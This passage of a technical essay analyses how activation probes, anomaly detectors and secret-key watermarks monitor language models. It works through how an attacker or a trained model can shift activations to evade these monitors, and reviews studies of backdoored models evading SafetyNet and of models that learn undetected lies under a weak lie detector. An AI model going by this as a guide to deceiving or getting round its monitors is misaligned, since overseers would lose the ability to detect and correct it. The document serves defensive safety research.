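### Distance and reconstruction error

The commonest anomaly detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs ordinary text through the model and computes the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which of their numbers rise and fall together. The squared distance of a new activation h from the mean is

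D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

If the directions vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An activation one unit from the mean in both has D² = 1² + (1/0.5)² = 5, so the direction that normally varies less contributes four times as much.

Inverting Σ is difficult with few examples. Activations from 200 prompts vary in at most 199 directions, and the formula would divide by zero in all the others. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes the common remedy of adding a small constant to every variance. Min and colleagues, who had 200 prompts, ignored correlations within each layer and divided each number by its own standard deviation.

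A single mean can also describe mixed traffic poorly. If half the ordinary text is code and half is conversation, an activation midway between the two may be close to the overall mean without resembling either. Some detectors therefore fit several clusters or measure the distance to the nearest stored example.

Other detectors score activations by reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a small network trained to compress ordinary activations into fewer numbers and rebuild them. Its score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, ‖h − ĥ‖², which tends to be large for activations unlike those it was trained on. Principal component analysis (PCA) also compresses activations, by keeping only the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. In the example above, it would keep the first direction and replace the value in the second with its mean. An activation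 3.3 units from the mean in the second direction then has an error of about 11, compared with an average of 0.25 for ordinary activations. But an activation 10 units from the mean in the first direction has no error, although the Mahalanobis distance would flag it.

### The cheapest shift under a limit

In the earlier example, the cheapest way to evade the probe at (0.8, 0.6) was to move 3.3 units along the direction that the task barely uses, at a cost of 0.055. Now suppose that the harmful activation starts at the ordinary mean in that direction, and that a detector flags anything more than three standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the attacker can move only 1.5 units. That lowers the probe's score by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the remaining 1.1 has to come from the direction the task needs, which takes a shift of 1.1/0.8 = 1.375. The cost is then

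½ × 4 × 1.375² + ½ × 0.01 × 1.5² ≈ 3.8

or nearly 70 times as much. If the standard deviation is 2, the attacker can move up to 6 units and the detector adds nothing. The last column of the table assumes that ordinary activations follow a bell curve.

| Ordinary standard deviation | Deviations allowed | Longest shift allowed | Least cost | Harmless activations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.055 | 0.3% |
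| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 32% |

Assuming that the activation starts at the mean probably makes the defender look stronger than it is. If the directions vary independently, a probe normally gives a direction positive weight because harmful examples have higher values along it. An activation that starts one unit above the mean can move 2.5 units before the detector flags it, which lowers the cost to 0.8. One that starts three units above the mean can make the full shift of 3.3 and end up close to the mean, so the attacker evades both monitors at a cost of 0.055. The detector would have flagged this activation before the shift, but the shift that evades the probe also brings it back into the range the detector treats as normal.

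The example also sets a separate limit for the barely used direction, whereas a Mahalanobis detector adds up squared deviations across thousands of directions, so one large deviation may barely change the total. Suppose activations have 5,120 numbers, as in Beam, and follow a bell curve in every direction. The total, D², then averages 5,120, and a threshold of about 5,360 flags 1% of harmless activations. The attacker's shift of 3.3 units is 6.6 standard deviations long, which raises the average D² by only 6.6², or about 44. The detector would flag about 3% of activations with this shift, compared with 1% of harmless ones.

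The defender could instead set a separate limit for each direction. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, each limit would have to be about 4.8 standard deviations, and the attacker's minimum capability loss would be about 1 rather than 3.8. That is still 18 times the loss from evading the probe alone.

Real detectors increase the attacker's loss of capability in this way only if ordinary activations vary little in the directions that a task barely uses. Min and colleagues found the clearest anomalies in low-variance directions, which is encouraging. But many of their attacks were not designed to evade a detector, so an attacker looking for a shift that sacrifices little capability might find one in a direction that varies more.

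### What detectors catch that classifiers miss

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the two kinds of monitor catch different things. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, they fine-tuned language models to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour excluded from the training data, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme flattery. The anomaly detector used the classifier's activations, not those of the model that wrote the answers.

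A 9-billion-parameter classifier had an average recall of 38.8% at a 1% false positive rate. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to its score raised average recall to 44.8%. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 1.8%. Adding four more classifiers instead of a different type of monitor gave an average recall of only 37.1%, because the five classifiers' scores were highly correlated.

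Feng and colleagues found that, in a larger classifier, familiar conversations mostly lay along one line running from safe to unsafe. The detector helped most with misbehaviour far from this line, so the geometry may explain where the gains came from. If an attacker moved an activation along the line towards the safe end, presumably neither the detector nor the classifier would flag it.

Min and colleagues found a related gap on Llama 3. Their detector flagged at least 92% of DAN jailbreaks, which use a well-known role-play template, but only 27% of harmful requests made in plain language. It detected the unusual disguise much more reliably than the harmful content. On their largest model, however, it also flagged 92% of the plain requests.

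Anomaly detectors are also inconsistent across tasks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. They fitted the detectors only to easy questions that the models answered in the normal way, then tested them on harder questions with either set of names. The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked on every model and task. On Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROCs for non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5.

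Different detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and a method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours. Two anomaly detectors may therefore make much the same errors, even if their formulas look different.

### SafetyNet

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, argue that combining anomaly detectors can work much better than this. Their defence, SafetyNet, uses four detectors: an autoencoder, a variant that also models the probability of each compressed representation, a PCA detector and one based on Mahalanobis distance. It raises an alarm if any of them fires. The main version monitors a single layer's attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others. A second version monitors activations.

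SafetyNet was tested on models from five families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each with a backdoor activated by a trigger word. It caught 98.9% of harmful samples on average. After the models were trained further to make harmful samples look ordinary, it still caught 89.8%. The share barely changed on three of the models, but it dropped from 99.7% to 86.2% on Gemma and from 100% to 69.1% on Llama 3.

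Chaudhary and Barez argue that the average is high because a model that evades one detector becomes visible to another. For two models, they also report the percentage of harmful samples that each detector caught before and after the evasion training.

| Monitored signal | PCA | Variational autoencoder | Mahalanobis | Autoencoder | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, attention | 27 → 4 | 18 → 39 | 24 → 66 | 89 → 37 | 93 → 78 |
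| Llama 3, attention | 19 → 96 | 3 → 82 | 81 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2, activations | 19 → 19 | 23 → 23 | 100 → 100 | 23 → 23 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 3, activations | 4 → 11 | 92 → 17 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 17 | 100 → 100 |

Only the first row clearly fits the explanation. On Llama 2's attention patterns, the model largely evaded the autoencoder and became easier for the Mahalanobis detector to catch, although the ensemble as a whole still got worse. On Llama 3's attention patterns, no detector caught fewer samples after the training, so the jump in PCA from 19% to 96% can't be a side effect of evading another detector. It looks more like an attack that failed. (The main results, where SafetyNet caught only 69.1% of Llama 3's samples under what appears to be the same attack, are hard to reconcile with this row.)

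On activations, the Mahalanobis detector caught everything before and after the training, so evading the autoencoders didn't make the model any easier for it to detect. The last row still shows the value of having this detector, since both autoencoders dropped to 17%.

None of the attacks targeted all four detectors at once. One was meant to make harmful patterns generally resemble ordinary ones, and another targeted the autoencoder. Chaudhary and Barez conclude that no scenario defeats every detector at once, but that conclusion covers only the attacks they tried. They also argue that the one remaining way to evade all four, removing the harmful information altogether, would make the harmful output worse. That would reduce the attacker's capability, but their detection rates don't show whether it happens.

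The detection rates look better than they are because the thresholds allow many false positives. Each detector flags samples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean for ordinary samples. If the scores were normally distributed, each detector would flag 2.3% of ordinary samples, and the four together would flag up to 9%. The actual rates seem to be higher. In the version that monitors activations, the Mahalanobis detector alone flagged 25.5% of ordinary samples on Llama 2 and 21% on Llama 3.

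On a second, harder set of backdoors, SafetyNet caught 82.1% of harmful samples with a threshold only half a standard deviation above the mean. If scores are normally distributed, each detector would flag 31% of harmless samples at that threshold. If the four detectors also raise false alarms independently, together they would flag 77%. The 82.1% detection rate could then mean that the detectors barely distinguish harmful samples from harmless ones.

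The reported AUROCs don't make clear how useful the defence is. The main results give SafetyNet an AUROC of 100% in every condition, which would mean that some threshold separates harmful from ordinary samples perfectly, but the detailed results give the ensembles only 66% to 78%. Recall at a 1% false positive rate would be a better measure of usefulness, but the published tables don't include it.

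Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker who controls a model's training can evade probes and anomaly detectors together, so developers can't rely on adding an anomaly detector to stop that attacker. It may still stop a user who can change only the text, because there may be no wording that both keeps the probe's score low and produces ordinary activations.

### Why a defender can't just tighten the limits

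In the worked example, narrowing the limit from three standard deviations to one would raise the least capability an attacker must give up from 3.8 to 9.0, but the detector would then flag about a third of harmless activations. The limit also has to allow for all harmless changes in activations. If such changes raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8, a defender who kept the limit at three of the old standard deviations would flag 6% of harmless activations. Moving the limit to three of the new standard deviations would reduce the attacker's minimum capability loss to 1.0.

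An unfamiliar language can make an anomaly detector flag almost every harmless input. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them, but the classifier and Mahalanobis detector together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6%, and recall on misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. So a defender can often fix a false alarm with little extra data once its cause is known, but it's harder to collect examples of every unusual but harmless input in advance.

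Typing errors are much more common, and they move activations a long way. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. In three models, this turned the activation at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average, without changing its length much. A 50° turn moves an activation by about 85% of its length. The effect fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

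About three typing errors per message, many of them near the end, cut the recall of a probe that read only the last token from 97.4% to 85.4% at 1% false positives. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Probes that pooled scores over the whole message lost at most half a point of recall, but they lost between 4 and 17 points, depending on the type of pooling, when every second word had an error. David and colleagues also found that adding a short fixed text after the message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, brought the last-token probe's recall back up to 98.7%.

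The tests used probes, not anomaly detectors, but the size of the shifts suggests a problem for any detector that scores each token. A detector fitted to clean text may flag ordinary users who misspell words. Including misspelled text widens the range of activations that count as normal, so attackers can shift activations further without being flagged. Scoring activations some distance after the misspelling should reduce both problems.

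Rounding errors matter much less. Computers round the numbers in a model slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) found that these differences change activations by about 1% of their length in bfloat16, a common low-precision number format. Across all the formats and batch sizes compared, only 0.076% of probe verdicts on prompts changed. The rounding errors also tended to be largest in the directions where activations varied most, so they shouldn't distort the Mahalanobis distance as much as errors concentrated in directions where activations vary little.

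The problem grows as the model writes, because a rounding error can change which token it chooses and therefore the rest of the answer. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, with 12.9% differing where the text had diverged and 0.15% where it had not. Detectors that compare an activation with its nearest neighbours are more sensitive to these errors. With bfloat16, about 3% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours changed at the prompt, and nearly 40% had changed by the twentieth token. Khatri used simple tasks, sentiment and spam, so verdicts could change more often on subtler kinds of harm.

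Updating a model can make a probe raise far more false alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to give 1% false positives, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by half or more in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

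Setting the threshold again on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels. Those prompts need protection because Shire and Kim found that tampering with 1% of them could leave the probe catching almost nothing.

An anomaly detector may need more than a new threshold after a model update, because μ and Σ describe the old model. Small changes in many directions add up in D². In the 5,120-dimensional example, a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds about 460 to D², and the detector would flag about 98% of harmless activations. The same detector would miss nearly all activations that moved 6.6 standard deviations in a single direction. Raising the threshold would stop the false alarms but let attackers change activations even further without being flagged, so the defender should recompute μ and Σ from the updated model.

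## Monitors designed to make evasion costly

Developers usually fit a monitor to a model they have already trained. Two studies from 2026 instead changed the model to suit the monitor. One used probes as a training signal to stop the model from giving the harmful or dishonest answers that the probes detect. The other trained a model to mark its harmful answers with a secret signal in its activations.

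### Probes as a training signal

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a four-step training loop. The model writes answers to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and probes score the activations at every token of those answers. The researchers then update the model's weights to lower the scores. Finally, they refit the probes to the changed model, using the same stored and labelled answers as before.

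The update minimises

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β × drift

where zₖ is the score from probe k and a positive score means harmful. With one probe, a token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore stops pushing once a token is clearly on the harmless side. The drift term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets its weight. Without this term, the model could satisfy the probes by writing gibberish in reply to everything.

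For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no training to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 40 new harmful requests, on Souly and colleagues' 0 to 1 scale. The single probe is linear, while the sixteen probes are non-linear and together flag a token if any one of them does.

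| Model | Probes | Before training | Frozen probes | Updated probes | Probes retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | Sixteen | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | One | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sixteen | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Training against frozen probes, which are not updated, left the models nearly as harmful as before. Refitting the probes after each model update reduced harmfulness much more, whether refitting began from the probes' current weights or from scratch. All these models kept at least 95% of their original general ability, averaged over three benchmarks, because the researchers selected only versions that did. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. Llama trained against sixteen updated probes fell from 58% to 51% at following instructions and rose from 50% to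 56% at grade-school maths, but each test had only about 100 questions, so both changes could be chance.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers from the models trained with updated probes. More often, the models reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish", or gave answers that looked compliant but contained only placeholders. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, was broken text, so the very low harmfulness scores reflect garbled output as well as better behaviour. The loss penalises harmful activations without specifying what a good answer would be.

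Training for honesty had no such side effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for deception and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer under pressure with the belief it states when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with sixteen non-linear probes and 75% with sixteen linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and general ability did not fall. The model became more honest by challenging false premises and admitting things it had previously concealed.

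### Why frozen probes fail

With frozen probes, the probe term of the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until even the harmful ones were on the harmless side of its boundary.

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones score −2. If training shifts every activation so that each score falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The probe no longer flags the average harmful answer, and its loss is zero. But the two averages are still 4 apart, and later layers can adjust to a shift that is the same for every input, so the model can behave as it did before.

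A refitted probe puts its boundary halfway between the new averages, at −3 on the old scale. Harmful answers score 2 again, so the shift no longer lowers the loss. To lower it permanently, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those of the stored harmless answers, and the simplest way to do that is to write less harmful answers. During training, the refitted linear probe's direction turned by as much as 90° from where it started.

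This outcome wasn't guaranteed. The stored answers came from a dataset, so a model could have learned to represent its own harmful answers differently, and the refitted probes would then have missed them. The drop in harmfulness shows that this mostly didn't happen within the experiment's 50 updates. Longer training could give a different result, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

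### More probes or fresher ones

In the table, replacing frozen probes with refitted ones lowered harmfulness by at least 0.31 in every comparison. Using sixteen probes instead of one changed it by at most 0.17, and not always in the same direction. On Llama, sixteen probes did better than one when the researchers updated the probes, but worse when they retrained them from scratch. On Mistral, the researchers also varied the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64. The trade-off between harmfulness and general ability stayed much the same, and one linear probe did about as well.

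Training for honesty worked better with sixteen linear probes than with one, by 12 percentage points. But that gap was measured on 100 prompts and is less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples. More probes may help with some properties, but the evidence that fresh probes help is much stronger.

Geometry may explain this. Sixteen frozen probes all classify some fixed region of activations as harmless, and one shift can move every activation into it, much as a single shift evaded many similar probes in the two-dimensional example. Refitting the probes moves that region each time the activations move.

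A smaller experiment supports this, with one exception. Wehner and Fritz (2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*) trained Gemma 3 1B against either one probe or ten. They fitted the ten to different samples of toxic text. All ten detected the same property, but their directions were about 75° apart on average. When the probe score was used as a penalty during training, 35% of answers were toxic with either one probe or ten, compared with 38% without a penalty. Training against a single probe lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, but a newly fitted probe reached 0.973.

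The exception was training in which the probes instead ranked pairs of answers for the model to learn from. Probes not used in that training had an AUROC of 0.994 when the model was trained with ten probes and 0.938 when it was trained with one. Wehner and Fritz still conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can retrain the probes. They ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so small differences mean little.

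Refitting to the same examples doesn't help against a user who controls only the text, because the model hasn't changed, so the defender needs new examples or another kind of monitor. Refitting is more useful to a company that hosts models its customers have fine-tuned, but it could not rely on the probe-based safety training itself. Further fine-tuning on only harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of one probe-trained Llama from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary safety-trained version stayed at about 0.12.

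### Whether the property stays detectable

Some researchers argue that developers should never train against monitors that read a model's internal state, because the model may learn to hide what the monitors detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this by fitting new linear probes to the trained models. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. New probes also worked on the models that had evaded frozen ones, as one would expect if those models had only shifted their activations.

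The harmfulness probes were not very good to begin with. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to a recall of only about 25% at 1% false positives. The main test used answers from a dataset, so it shows that the trained models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they process it, but not that a probe would catch them hiding something in their own answers. In one example, an answer turned a request about bombs into a dessert recipe, and a new probe's highest scores were on the word "bomb", which suggests that the probe may respond partly to the topic.

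### When training produces honesty and when concealment

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) identifies conditions under which training with a lie detector makes a model honest and conditions under which the model learns to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They fitted a linear lie detector to a language model's activations on 5% of the examples, and simulated raters used it to compare the answers in the rest. The raters scored an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Cundy and Gleave then trained a model on these preferences.

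With these values, a model that lies indiscriminately does worse than an honest one whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At 70% recall, such lies are worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, while the truth is worth 1. A model therefore gains from lying only if it can find the lies that the detector misses.

The results fit this calculation. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and receives a reward for each, so it can learn which lies the detector misses. When the detector's recall was below roughly 70% to 75%, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers and almost always evaded the detector. When recall was 95%, it lied in only 8%. Training on fixed pairs of answers, which doesn't let the model explore, kept lies below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

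The penalty for drift also mattered. At about 70% recall, the model stayed honest under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it gave undetected lies in about 90% of answers. At about 90% recall, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with recall above 90%, a training method with little exploration, a strong drift penalty and a second detector that is not used in training. They say it is unclear whether these measures would be enough for much more capable models, which may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

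The detector always read the original model's activations, even when scoring the trained model's answers. The trained model therefore couldn't evade it by shifting its own activations and had to change the wording of its answers instead. Refitting the detector to the old examples would have changed nothing here, because the developer would have needed labelled examples of the new lies. A lower threshold would have caught many of those lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

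### A secret direction

An attacker who can copy a monitor, or build a close imitation, can test attacks in private and send only the ones that evade it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this by having the monitor read a direction in activation space that stays secret even if the attacker knows how the method works.

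To generate the key, the provider seeds a random number generator and draws a vector w with as many entries as an activation has numbers. Each entry comes from a normal distribution. The monitor then measures how closely the activation hₜ at each token t points in the direction of w, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cₜ = hₜ·w / (‖hₜ‖ ‖w‖)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. An untrained model has no reason to point its activations towards w, so the provider fine-tunes it to do so when it writes something harmful. The loss for each token of a harmful answer is

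driftₜ − λrₜcₜ

and for a harmless answer the minus sign becomes a plus. Training therefore raises the cosine for harmful answers and lowers it for harmless ones, while the drift term keeps the model's predictions close to the original. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight rₜ rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the answer, because the later tokens are usually more explicitly harmful. Giving every token the same weight worked less well.

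When the model is in use, the provider averages the cosines over the answer and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. As with a probe, the provider sets the threshold using harmless answers. Scoring takes one short calculation per token and doesn't require a second model. But averaging could dilute a short harmful passage in a long answer, as it did for Google's mean-pooled probe.

During training, a text classifier marks where the harm in each example begins. Aremu and colleagues describe their method as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations, so the watermark may also reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

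### Why a guessed key is almost useless

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Suppose u is a random vector of length 1 with d entries. If we choose the axes so that w lies along the first one, the cosine between u and w is u's first entry. The squares of u's entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each square is 1/d on average, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size.

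For activations with 5,120 numbers, like Beam's, the cosine between a random direction and the true w has a standard deviation of 0.014, and a cosine of that size corresponds to an angle of about 89°. A cosine as high as 0.1 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero, which happens for about one random direction in a trillion. If an attacker guessed a direction and managed to lower the activation by 10 units along it, the component along the true w would typically change by only 0.14.

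Near-orthogonality also lets a provider use many keys at once. Aremu and colleagues taught a model invented personal data about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate secret direction. When the model disclosed someone's data, the detector identified the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. It also caught about 80% of disclosures at a threshold that flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000.

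But an attacker may be able to evade the monitor without finding w. The model itself produces the watermark, and only when it represents an answer as harmful. If a request leads to a harmful answer that the model doesn't represent as harmful, the watermark will be weak whatever the key. Aremu and colleagues found that attacks on one key worked less often on others. They attribute the attacks that did carry over to answers that produce a weak watermark across keys.

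### How well the watermark worked

Adaptive attacks evaded the watermark 37% of the time and each of the study's other monitors, two text classifiers and a probe, between 79% and 93% of the time.

The watermark's main advantage is against attackers who adapt, rather than in overall accuracy. At 1% false positives, it missed between 34% and 68% of the harmful answers produced by four families of published attacks that were not designed to evade it. It still had the best result on three of the four families, and the probe had the best on the other. On ordinary harmful answers, the watermark missed 33%, more than the probe (27%) and the better text classifier (20%), although it had the highest AUROC of the four monitors.

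The watermark also made the model somewhat worse. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.1% on grade-school maths and from 22.4% to 19.8% on harder maths. Instruction following dropped by about 2 points, and scores on the other reasoning and knowledge tests changed by less than 1.5 points in either direction. In a model twice the size, instruction following hardly changed. Aremu and colleagues suggest that small changes to activations can disrupt multi-step calculations.

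All these results assume that attackers receive no feedback from the detector. If a provider blocked flagged answers immediately, attackers could learn something about the key from whether each answer was blocked or delivered. The provider therefore has to deliver the answer, record the alarm and act later, which makes the method better suited to investigations and account bans than to preventing the release of dangerous information. Even a ban gives attackers some feedback, though it is late and imprecise. The study also excludes attackers who can read the model's activations.

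### Lost capability, search effort and uncertainty

Evading a monitor can make the attacker's answers worse, take a long time, or leave the attacker unsure whether the attack worked. The watermark mainly creates uncertainty. If the key were public, an attacker could test attacks in advance and send only the ones that worked. When the key is secret, an attacker with a 37% chance of evasion will probably set off an alarm. Someone who needed three answers would get all of them unnoticed only about 5% of the time if the attempts were independent. If an attack either always evades the key or never does, the chance stays at 37% for any number of answers. The uncertainty disappears if the key leaks, and it matters little to someone who can easily replace a banned account.

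Providers of closed models may already have some of this protection. Aremu and colleagues note that attackers don't know the weights of such models, so they can't build an exact copy to practise on. A secret key adds the most protection when attackers can closely imitate the model, for example when a company hosts a version of a model whose weights are public.

The study also reports that 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks evaded the detectors for four different keys, and that 6 of those 16 also evaded a fifth. That is about 170 candidates per success, so if each cost 10 cents to try, a successful attack would cost about $17. An automated attacker can afford this, and the price falls as computing gets cheaper. Six out of 16 is 37.5%, which suggests that the published evasion rate of 37% may be based on only 16 attacks. If so, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 61%, which is still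 below the lowest rate for the other monitors.

Lost capability would be the most durable of these penalties, since it would remain even for an attacker who knew the key and could search for as long as necessary. Aremu and colleagues did not measure whether evasion reduced capability. They counted an evasion only if a language model classified the answer as harmful, which excludes refusals but doesn't establish that the instructions were correct. The loss in maths ability can't replace that measurement, because it affects every user of the watermarked model, whether or not they try to evade the monitor.

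Training against probes made the models' answers to harmful requests worse, and many were useless. Nobody was trying to evade a monitor at the time. To test whether evasion reduces capability, researchers would have to restore the harmful behaviour, make it evade newly fitted probes, and then score the answers. The attacks in the study were not adapted to the defence.

Cundy and Gleave come closest to observing a loss of capability from evasion. When the drift penalty was weak, the model's undetected lies became increasingly degenerate, and at the weakest setting they all followed one stilted template, which would be less likely to deceive anyone. The experiment doesn't show that evasion was responsible, because a weak drift penalty can by itself allow a model's language to deteriorate, and the experiment didn't include a model trained under the same weak penalty without a detector. At the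 standard penalty, the answers were much more varied and fluent.
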